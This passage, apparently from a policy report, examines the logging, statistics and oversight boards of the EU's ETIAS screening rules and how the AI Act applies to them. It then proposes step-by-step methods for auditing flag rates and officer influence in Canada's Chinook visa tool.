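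The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/627* (2021) sets out the logging rules. Each operation has a separate log entry with a time stamp and the identity of the authority and the official. Authorised staff and data protection officers at eu-LISA, Frontex and the national units can read the logs for specified purposes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, and national data protection authorities can obtain the logs on request.

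This comes close to a central log, but its search function may be too limited for an auditor. The decision requires eu-LISA to make entries searchable by author, date and type of operation, but does not mention searches by indicator, by the applicant's nationality or by the outcome of the case. An auditor might have to extract a whole class of entries and sort them to find out how often an indicator had matched.

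The decision's preamble also limits use of the logs to verifying compliance with data-processing obligations and keeping the data secure and intact. One of those obligations is that processing must not result in discrimination on the listed grounds, and checking that requires counting flags. A cautious official could still conclude that the limits exclude research into flag rates. Frontex staff may also use the logs for the Central Unit's regular audits, which must assess the effect on fundamental rights.

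The EU keeps an approved application while the authorisation is valid, for up to three years, and a refused one for five years after the decision. It deletes the logs a year after the retention period ends. But if the Central Unit deletes the screening rule that led to a refusal, the EU must delete the application file within seven days.

The exception protects travellers, because a discredited suspicion should not stay on Marko's file for five years. But withdrawing a discriminatory indicator also deletes the files of the people it harmed and starts the one-year countdown to deleting the logs. The Central Unit could avoid losing the evidence by recording the number of matches and refusals, without names, before it deletes the indicator.

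### Statistics that leave out the indicators

The European Union's regulation requires several publications, none of which has to include a flag rate or hit rate for the indicators:

| Publication | What it must contain | What it need not contain |
|---|---|---|
| eu-LISA's quarterly statistics | Authorisations issued and refused by nationality, with grounds for refusal | Any count of matches |
| Central Unit's annual report | Applications issued automatically, verified by the unit, handled manually in each country, and refused by country of origin | Matches by indicator or nationality |
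| Commission's evaluation, three years after launch and then every four years | An assessment of the screening rules and of the effect on fundamental rights | A count of matches or refusals for the screening rules |

Suppose the annual report shows that the Central Unit verified 100,000 applications and that national units refused 10,000 of them, and suppose 40,000 of the applications had matched only an indicator and the other 60,000 only a database. The published totals would be the same whether 200 of the refusals came from the indicator group, a refusal rate of 0.5%, or 4,000 did, a rate of 10%. The grounds for refusal would help only a little, because "illegal immigration risk" could describe a former overstayer found in a database as well as someone like Marko.

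The omission is odd, because the same law requires such figures for other parts of the system. The Commission's evaluation must give the number of matches with Interpol's databases, the number of refusals that followed, and the number of refusals that took account of the watchlist. The law has no equivalent requirement for the indicators, although they are the part most likely to flag people who have done nothing.

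The EDPS noticed a similar gap before the rules were final. In 2021 comments, it objected that a draft decision about the risks provided for an evaluation but set no rules for it (EDPS, 2021). It suggested comparing the number of people profiled as a risk with the number finally refused, and checking whether the defined risks led to discrimination. In separate comments that month, the EDPS (2021) wrote that the indicators should minimise the number of innocent people wrongly identified. Without the suggested comparison, it would be hard to know whether the Central Unit had achieved this.

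The Commission could still obtain the figures, because it may ask eu-LISA for statistics on specific aspects of how the regulation is working, and matches per indicator would seem to qualify. But this depends on the Commission, which defined the risks, choosing to ask.

### The two boards

The ETIAS Screening Board advises on the indicators, and the Central Unit must consult it before introducing, revising or deleting one. Its members represent the national units, Frontex and Europol (the EU police agency). Because its members' own staff handle the matches, the board is well placed to notice when an indicator produces too much work for too little result, but it is less likely to represent travellers' interests.

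The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board must regularly appraise the effect of ETIAS on fundamental rights and make recommendations to the Screening Board. Its five members are Frontex's fundamental rights officer and one representative each from Frontex's consultative forum, the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The board may see the Central Unit's audits and the Screening Board's information and files, and one member may attend the Screening Board's meetings as an adviser. It must publish an annual report.

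FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board holds elections* (2024) dates the guidance board's creation to 14 November 2022. The board's first annual report covered 2023 and came out in August 2024, according to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*. The report gives an overview of the board's structure, organisation and main areas of work, according to Frontex's announcement, *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board releases its first annual report*. In June 2025 the members discussed how to write screening rules and how to assess indicators before using them, according to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*. By April 2026 they had moved on to evaluating the rules before and after use, according to FRA.

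This work could not produce findings about real flags, because there are none yet. It may still prove valuable, because if the guidance board persuades the Central Unit to settle its criteria before the first results arrive, nobody can choose a test to suit those results.

### How much the guidance board can do

The main objection to the guidance board is that it has too little power. FRA, one of its members, consistently describes the board's role as advisory. Its recommendations go to the Screening Board, which must consider them but only advises the Central Unit, which decides. The guidance board therefore has no vote on an indicator and cannot suspend one, and the regulation sets no deadline for the Central Unit to explain why it has disregarded a recommendation.

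The board's access is also indirect, because the Commission's decision does not include it among those who can read the logs. The board can read audits, but these are carried out by the Central Unit, which also writes the indicators. If an audit examined only whether staff met the 12-hour deadline, the board would not learn from it how many Serbians the indicators had flagged.

Statewatch, a group that monitors EU policing and border control, raises a broader concern about Frontex's growing access to data in *Frontex and interoperable databases*. It argues that operational uses of data have fairly obvious consequences, such as a refusal of entry, while the consequences of statistical uses are more obscured and potentially further-reaching. For example, indicators based on overstay statistics can affect every later applicant who resembles the people who overstayed, whereas a record of one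 overstay affects only that person's file.

The board's independence is less of a concern than its allocation of seats might suggest. Frontex lists the chair as Sebastian Hümmeler, an adviser at Germany's data protection authority, and the consultative forum's representative works for the Council of Europe. However, Frontex pays for and hosts the board's meetings and provides its secretariat, and the deputy chair works in Frontex's fundamental rights office.

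The strongest safeguard comes from the board members' other jobs. The EDPS can request the logs and order an EU body to stop unlawful processing, which the board cannot do. A suspicion that arises at a board meeting could therefore lead to a formal EDPS investigation, if the EDPS has enough staff and its representative can pass the matter on. National data protection authorities would have to act instead where the work was done by national officials, such as the one in Austria.

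### What the AI Act adds

The ETIAS regulation covers a single system, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess the risk of irregular migration posed by someone who wants to enter the EU, help authorities examine visa applications, or evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agency that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before the British dispute over the marriage tool's criteria ended.

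The Act also does not list what the logs of a visa or benefits tool must contain. It gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Logs for other tools must record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. One developer could reasonably read this as requiring a record of every flag, but another might log software errors and version changes without the applicant's nationality or the final decision.

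The Act sets up an EU database in which providers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. Most of it will be public. Systems for migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement go into a restricted section, which contains less information and is open only to the Commission and certain supervisory authorities. Marko therefore could not look up a system that assesses travellers, although a parent in Sweden could look up one that assesses benefit claims.

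Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have more access under Article 77. They can obtain documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test of the system. A test could show whether changing an applicant's nationality or city changes the result, even if the logs are poor. But Article 77 refers to national authorities, so it does not obviously help the ETIAS guidance board.

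### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to postpone the date for visa, border and benefits systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

Public authorities have longer, until August 2030, to bring existing high-risk systems into line, unless the design changes significantly, in which case the duties apply sooner. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, any AI components of ETIAS and other large EU databases that are in service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. If ETIAS starts in the first half of 2027, any such components could therefore operate for more than three years before the Act's logging duty applied to them, although the ETIAS regulation's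 own logging rules would apply from the first day.

### Is a list of keywords an AI system?

The Act covers only AI systems, and its definition turns on whether the software "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act does not govern Canadian or British agencies at home, but their tools are useful for testing where the line falls:

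| Tool | Where its criteria come from | Would it be an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook's keyword list | Words chosen by officers | Almost certainly not |
| The Dutch student-grant profile | Fixed points for education, age and distance | Probably not |
| IPIC | Rules written by staff | Probably not |
| Canada's ITAT | Patterns found by machine learning | Yes |
| Sweden's parental-allowance model | Machine learning from past cases | Yes |
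| ETIAS screening rules | Combinations chosen by the Central Unit | Depends on how the unit finds and applies them |

An officer who enters "Meridian" has defined the rule, and the software only searches for the word. Excluding such software from the definition of AI is reasonable, since otherwise the search box in an email program might qualify. But the definition is much less satisfactory for deciding what needs oversight. Under the Act, a profile like the one that led to the Dutch government's apology would probably need no automatic log and no database entry.

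ETIAS is harder to classify. The Act mentions ETIAS by name in its transitional rules, but those rules concern AI components and do not make the whole system AI. If officials read the overstay statistics and choose the combinations themselves, the screening rules look like a more elaborate keyword list. If machine learning finds the combinations, the tool that finds them is an AI system, but the program that then compares Marko's form with the finished list might not be. Canada has the same difficulty when patterns from ITAT become indicators in Chinook. A regulator who examined the two programs separately could miss that one supplies the other's criteria.

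### Is a tool exempt if a person decides?

The usual defence, that a human official makes the decision, does not by itself exempt an AI system in one of the Act's high-risk categories. Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions, one of which is that it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. Software that translates an applicant's bank statements or sorts documents into folders could qualify.

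The exemption for preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or behaviour. A model that scores visa applicants for the risk of overstaying profiles them, so it would remain high-risk even if an officer read every file in full. The ETIAS regulation describes its screening rules as an algorithm enabling profiling, so if those rules are an AI system, they cannot qualify for the exemption.

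Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as profiling, a point already in dispute over IPIC. An EU provider first judges its own system. It must document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system. For migration tools, this registration also goes into the restricted section, so a lawyer acting for a refused traveller could not see or dispute the provider's claim to an exemption.

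The AI Act does not cover a keyword list, because such a list falls outside its definition of AI. An agency could train a model on old cases, copy the ten most predictive combinations into a list by hand and retire the model. The list would fall outside the Act, though travellers would face much the same flags as before. The ETIAS regulation handles this better, because its logging duties apply to all data processing in the system, whatever kind of software is used.

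## How an auditor can rebuild the missing figures, and who must take part

The EU will log every ETIAS match from the day the system starts, but Chinook has no such log. Anyone who wants to know how often Chinook has flagged visa applicants must reconstruct the figure from the surviving lists and files. An independent auditor with a legal right to IRCC's records, such as Canada's Auditor General, could recover much of the missing information. The steps in this table are a proposal, not a record of a past audit.

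| Step | People the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Recover past lists of indicators | Officers who wrote them, records managers |
| 2. Extract flags from case notes | Data engineers, readers who check the results by hand |
| 3. Replay the old lists over archived applications | Data engineers, an officer who knows how Chinook matches words |
| 4. Compare groups of applicants | A statistician, a holder of demographic data, staff who verify documents |
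| 5. Have officers decide old cases again, with flags randomly shown or hidden | Officers from other visa offices, their managers |
| 6. Log every flag for a fixed period | Software staff, a privacy specialist |
| 7. Judge the results and act | Lawyers, applicants' representatives, cleared reviewers, an official able to withdraw an indicator |

### Recovering the old lists

The auditor should first ask IRCC to stop deleting material connected with indicators. Records managers can then identify which shared drives, mailboxes and backups might hold earlier versions of the lists. Officers submit indicators for entry into Chinook, so their emails or forms may survive even where someone has overwritten the list itself. Tao reports that IRCC is reducing the functions of GCMS as it moves to a new platform, so the auditor should copy the relevant notes before that happens.

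For each indicator, the auditor needs the exact word, the visa office that used it, the type of application it covered, and the dates it was on the list. If nobody recorded the dates, the auditor can estimate them from the case notes. If the earliest file flagged for "Meridian" is from 3 March and the latest is from 20 November, the word was probably on the list for at least that period, though it may have been there longer without matching anything.

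The auditor also has to interview the officers who wrote the list. Without their explanation, "Meridian" might look like a crude attempt to target one employer's staff. Some officers will worry about blame, so the auditor should tell them that the interviews are about the list and will not affect anyone's performance review.

### Extracting flags from case notes

A program can search GCMS for flag words and for the "N/A" that marks an unflagged Chinook file. It should count a blank field as unknown, not as "no flag". IRCC's data engineers know how the system stores these entries, but the auditor should also have an engineer, because a small choice in a search can change the count. For example, a search for files marked "Chinook 3+" would miss some recent ones. Tao cites the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who has noticed officers using "Chinook 1.5+" since September 2024.

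The program will make mistakes, and the auditor has to measure them. Two people read a random sample of files without seeing the program's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. The auditor then compares their answers with the program's to calculate the share of real flags that the program finds and the share of unflagged files that it wrongly marks as flagged.

In an invented example, Chinook flags 8% of applicants in group A and 4% in group B. The program finds 90% of the flags and wrongly finds a flag in 2% of the unflagged files.

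| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True flag rate | 8% | 4% |
| Real flags found | 0.90 × 8% = 7.20% | 0.90 × 4% = 3.60% |
| False flags added | 0.02 × 92% = 1.84% | 0.02 × 96% = 1.92% |
| Observed flag rate | 9.04% | 5.52% |

The group ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6 because the false flags add nearly the same amount to both groups. In group B, they make up about a third of everything the program flags. An auditor who ignored these errors would understate the disparity.

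The correction reverses the arithmetic:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of flags found − false-flag rate)

For group A this gives (9.04% − 2%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 8%. For group B it gives (5.52% − 2%) ÷ 0.88, or 4%, so the ratio is 2 again.

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the auditor assumed the program wrongly marked 1% of unflagged files instead of 2%, the corrected ratio would be about 1.8. At 3% it would be about 2.4. The hand-read sample therefore has to be fairly large. If 6% of all files have a flag, a random sample of 2,300 would contain about 138 flagged files, enough to estimate the share of flags the program finds to within roughly five percentage points.

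The error rates may also differ between groups. If most of group B applied through an office where officers write notes in French, and the program handles French badly, applying the same correction to everyone would create a false disparity or hide a real one. The auditor should check each large office separately.

### Replaying the old lists

A replay doesn't depend on what officers copied into GCMS. For each application, the engineers must use the list in force on the day an officer processed it. They need help from someone who knows how the tool matches words. The tool might match "Meridian" only as an exact word, or also match "Meridian's" and "Meridiana", and it might search only the employer's name or the whole form.

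Comparing the replay with the notes is more informative than either source alone:

| | Notes record a flag | Notes record no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Replay finds a match | The sources agree | The officer forgot to copy the flag, or worked without Chinook |
| Replay finds no match | The recovered list is incomplete or has the wrong dates | The sources agree |

If many files fall into the lower left cell, the auditor should go back to the records managers before calculating anything.

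The engineers can also remove one indicator and run the replay again. If removing "Meridian" eliminates 400 flags, 350 of them on applicants from one country, the auditor knows that this indicator accounts for a large part of that country's flag rate, which they could not have learned from group totals alone.

A replay shows which files had a matching word, but not which marks an officer saw. It is also unreliable if someone has updated the archived form since the decision. To replay ITAT, the department's data-mining tool, the engineers would need both the applications and the version of the model that was running at the time, and IRCC may not have kept every version.

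### Comparing flag rates

The statistician can start with citizenship, age and gender, which IRCC already records. Linking records through a statistics office, as in the Netherlands, would probably not work for race, because Statistics Canada is unlikely to hold that data on someone like Nadia, who has never lived in Canada. For most visa applicants, the auditor would have to rely on citizenship and country of birth, or ask a sample of them to describe their own background.

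How many files the comparison needs depends on the size of the gap. With true flag rates of 8% and 4%, the usual formula gives:

files per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two groups had the same flag rate, an audit would wrongly report a difference about one time in 20. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means four audits in five would detect a gap of this size.

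That calculation assumes people read every file correctly. With the extraction errors from the example, the gap narrows to about 3.5 percentage points and the auditor needs about 850 files per group. With only 550, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 61%. But once the program works, it can process every file in GCMS, so sample size matters most for an auditor who has to read files by hand.

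Detecting a gap is also easier than measuring it. In 1,100 hand-read files, the auditor would expect 44 flags in group A and 22 in group B. The ratio is 2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. This result justifies looking further, but the interval is too wide to conclude that Chinook flags one group twice as often.

The statistician should choose the groups before seeing any results. Someone who compares 50 nationalities with the average, each at the 5% level, can expect two or three apparent disparities from chance alone. The sample should also be safe from manipulation. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes how a published random number, or seed, can determine every random choice a program makes, which lets others repeat the selection. If IRCC fixes the list of files before anyone draws the seed, neither side can steer the sample towards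 convenient cases.

### Why hit rates mislead when only flagged cases are checked

The auditor will want hit rates as well, but these can be badly misleading if staff check only flagged applications. In another invented example, staff ask employers to confirm the payslips in every flagged application. The auditor then has them do the same for 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged applications in each group.

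| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged and checked | 800 | 400 |
| Forgeries found | 80 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 10% |
| Forgeries in 1,000 unflagged files | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated forgeries in all unflagged files | 92 | 288 |
| Estimated total | 172 | 328 |

The random check shows that group B has nearly twice as many forgeries as group A, and that the existing indicators miss almost nine in ten of group B's. Before the check, the tool looks fair because the hit rates are equal. An officer might conclude that group A is the greater problem, since the flags found twice as many forgeries there, and add more indicators aimed at it. The extra flags would then uncover more forgeries in group A and seem to prove the officer right.

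The staff who verify the payslips must not know which files were flagged, or they may check those more closely. They should record whether the employer issued the payslip, not whether IRCC refused the application.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using records from outside the agency. *Better Together?* describes a child-protection experiment that linked 4,681 reported cases to hospital admissions across the state. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not a social worker has visited the family, so the records also covered children in uninvestigated cases. Immigration has a partial equivalent in border records, which might show whether visitors left on time, but only for people officers let in.

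### What experiments have found about officials and flags

For *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, Mach (2026) interviewed the lawyers behind AIMICI, the AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally. Karina Juma, one of its founders, said IRCC's AI strategy does not address how much a tool influences the officer. No published experiment has measured this influence for Chinook, but several recent studies have measured it for other tools.

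The closest comparison is a risk-assessment tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Until 2017 it could recommend detaining someone, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. The agency then stopped it from recommending release. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of decisions, although people still made the final choice. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation. A flag might therefore influence the outcome through a manager even when the officer who first sees it disagrees with it.

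Studies of child protection have found smaller and less consistent effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. The score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. In a western US county, a technical fault meant that staff could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this fault to study the score's effect across about 130,000 observations. The score mainly reduced investigations of low-risk families, and the effect faded with time.

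Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions suggest why the effects appear at the ends of the scale. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that workers ignored scores in the middle and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their view, they tended to explain the difference away, for instance by saying the algorithm relied too much on a family's history.

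Officials can also react in unplanned ways. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at employment agencies predictions of how long jobseekers would stay unemployed, hoping to shift effort towards those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

An older paper, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reports a set of Dutch experiments that found no automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's advice. But the last experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when they had good reason to be wary of algorithms.

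A Chinook flag probably resembles an extreme score more than a middling one, because it warns of risk and stands out from the "N/A" on other files. Visa officers also have fewer ways to question it than the child-protection workers did. Those workers discussed cases in teams and could attribute an odd score to family history, whereas Nadia's officer was alone and could not explain the word he saw. This is a reason to expect the flag to have some influence, but the studies differ too much to predict how much.

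A flag's influence is the difference between what officers do when they see it and what they would have done otherwise. An auditor therefore cannot measure it just by counting how often officers refuse flagged applicants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Some of them would have made the same decisions without the tool.

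### Deciding old cases again

To measure that difference, the auditor takes archived applications that Chinook flagged and removes the original decisions and notes. Officers from other offices then decide the applications again, some with the flag visible and some without. The new decisions don't affect the applicants. Managers have to agree to release the officers from other work, and someone outside the team keeps the list of which applications had their flags hidden.

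IRCC already does something similar with another tool. Tao reports that the department sends 10% of files from its visitor-visa triage system for manual quality control, and that its impact assessment says officers do not know the triage result. Tao doubts this, because being asked to assess an applicant's eligibility suggests that the model did not approve the case. An auditor would have to check Chinook's layout for similar clues, such as an empty column where the flag usually appears, which would reveal the experiment to officers.

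Hiding flags at random, file by file, seems the obvious method, but it can give the wrong answer because people adapt. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. An officer who has seen flags for years may grow tired of them, or may come to treat a file without one as safe. The following refusal rates, again invented, all concern flagged applications of similar strength:

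| Officer's past experience | Flag on this file | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | Hidden | 30% |
| No flags | Shown | 38% |
| Years of flags | Shown | 33% |
| Years of flags | Hidden | 27% |

The first flag an officer sees raises the refusal rate by eight percentage points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. Habit then reduces that increase by five points, so the overall effect of working with flags is three points. If the auditor tested only experienced officers and hid some of their flags, the apparent effect would be six points, from 27% to 33%. Three of those points would come from officers relaxing when they saw no flag.

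Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each decision-maker, rather than each case, to a condition. Some always see the algorithm's output, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered dates. The software keeps recording its output even when it is hidden, and its rules stay fixed, so IRCC would have to freeze the indicator list during the exercise. IRCC might be able to find officers with no experience of flags, because Chinook is optional and the department recruits new staff.

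The exercise could require thousands of decisions. If flags raised the refusal rate from 30% to 40%, the auditor would need about 350 decisions in each condition to detect the effect. If they raised it from 30% to 33%, the auditor would need nearly 3,800 in each. At 20 files a day, the larger exercise would take about 375 days of officers' time, and more if officers differ greatly in how strict they are. Officers may also read more carefully when they know an auditor is watching, so a small effect in the exercise would not prove that flags have little influence in a busy office.

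### Logging new flags

The software should keep a central log of matches for a period such as six months, including the visa office and the result of any document check. It must also count the applications without a match, since nobody can calculate a flag rate without that count. Codes can replace names and keywords. In the Excel version, software staff could add a routine that writes one line to a protected file before the officer deletes the sheet.

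*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) gives a wider account of what such records should cover. It treats an automated decision as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues through design and daily use to later investigations. At each stage, the organisation should keep the records that a particular reviewer will need. These must include what people actually do, because practice often departs from the manual. For Chinook, this could include which documents an officer opened.

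They also warn against recording everything. A huge log can make the important entries hard to find, and it creates a store of personal information that someone could leak or misuse for surveillance. A privacy specialist should therefore help design the log and set a date for destroying it.

Six months of logging would also improve the estimates for earlier years. If the log contains 1,000 matches and the GCMS notes for the same files contain 900, officers failed to copy one flag in ten. The auditor can adjust older counts for the same rate of omission if officers' habits have not changed much.

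Six months may be too short to judge a rare indicator. With 100 matches and a hit rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points. An indicator that matches five times a month would produce only 30 matches in that time, so the auditor would have to group it with similar ones or keep logging.

### Proving that a secret list was applied consistently

A log is only convincing if outsiders believe nobody has altered it. Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. IRCC would run each version of the keyword list through a program that produces a short code, and publish the code. Nobody could work out the keywords from the code. If IRCC later gave an auditor the list and a digital key, the auditor could confirm that the list was the same one IRCC had when it published the code.

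A zero-knowledge proof also lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. IRCC could seal the list, Nadia's application and the result, then prove that applying the list to her application produces that result. She could check the proof without learning the keyword, and know that the software had applied the same list to her application as to everyone else's.

This would rule out some abuses, such as secretly adding a word to catch one person and removing it afterwards. It would not show that the words on the list were good indicators, since "Meridian" could be matched consistently and still be a poor one. An agency could also still destroy the key, although its failure to reveal what it had committed to would then be obvious. Kroll and colleagues add that such tools are much more powerful when designers include them from the start, so Chinook's move to the cloud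 is a good opportunity to build them in.

The methods are less mature for more complex software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the time and memory needed for a proof about a neural network depend heavily on the network's design, and instead proposes secure hardware that certifies which program ran. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines weaknesses in the assumptions behind cryptographic certificates for models. Searching a form for a word is far simpler than running a neural network, so these difficulties should matter less for Chinook.

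Canada could start with just the sealed list of keywords, since an auditor with clearance can read and rerun them. Zero-knowledge proofs would then be useful mainly for convincing applicants who do not trust the auditor.

### Judging the results and acting on them

The audit needs lawyers because statistics cannot show whether a disparity is acceptable. Suppose an indicator flags one nationality three times as often as others and uncovers a forgery in one case out of five. Lawyers would have to judge whether this is lawful, whether a narrower indicator would do, and whether the federal directive on automated decisions applies. Tao found that the Treasury Board Secretariat had told IRCC that the risk flags in Chinook's indicator module may count as automated decision-making.

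Reviewers with security clearance should see the actual words, because some problems are visible only in them. For example, a list of coded indicators might look balanced even though the words behind it include an ethnic surname.

Applicants need representatives who can explain how a flag affects them, because a table of delays may not show it. A three-week delay, for example, would make Nadia miss her sister's wedding. AIMICI, a non-profit organisation launched in October 2025, is an obvious candidate. Mach reports that it has already produced reports for courts and for the Treasury Board Secretariat. IRCC told two of AIMICI's founders that the group's feedback had been crucial to the department's AI strategy. AIMICI's members could also ask clients, including successful applicants, for permission to give their files to the auditor, who could check them against what IRCC supplies.

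AIMICI should not run the audit, however. Its founders include lawyers who represent people IRCC has refused, and the department could fairly object to their choosing the sample or reading the keywords. They can still comment on the plan before the audit starts and question the findings afterwards.

Somebody must then have the power to act, which the ETIAS guidance board lacks. In Canada, a senior official outside the unit that writes the indicators should have to keep, narrow or withdraw each one within a fixed time and give written reasons. For "Meridian", with 400 matches and one forged payslip, the official should replace the entry with "Meridian Trading" or remove it. The replay would also list the refused applicants whom the old entry had flagged, and IRCC could offer them a new decision by an officer who does not see the flag.

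### What no method can recover

The officers' working notes were deleted, along with any remarks about flags. Asking the officers would seldom help, because few people remember one application among thousands from three years ago.

A flag is also permanently lost if the officer did not copy it into the file and nobody kept that version of the list. The auditor can use the copying errors found during the logging period to estimate how many flags were lost this way, but cannot identify which applicants had them.

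An auditor can verify a payslip years later, but not whether Nadia would have gone home after the wedding.

Even the experiment with hidden flags gives only an average effect. If officers refuse 40 of every 100 flagged applicants when they see the flag and 30 when they do not, the flag accounts for about ten of the 40 refusals, assuming it never makes an officer more lenient. The data don't show which ten. If Nadia is among the 40 and nothing else distinguishes her case, the chance that the flag caused her refusal is about one in four. This would be a strong argument for reconsidering all 40 applications, but it would not prove in court that the word "Meridian" caused her refusal.
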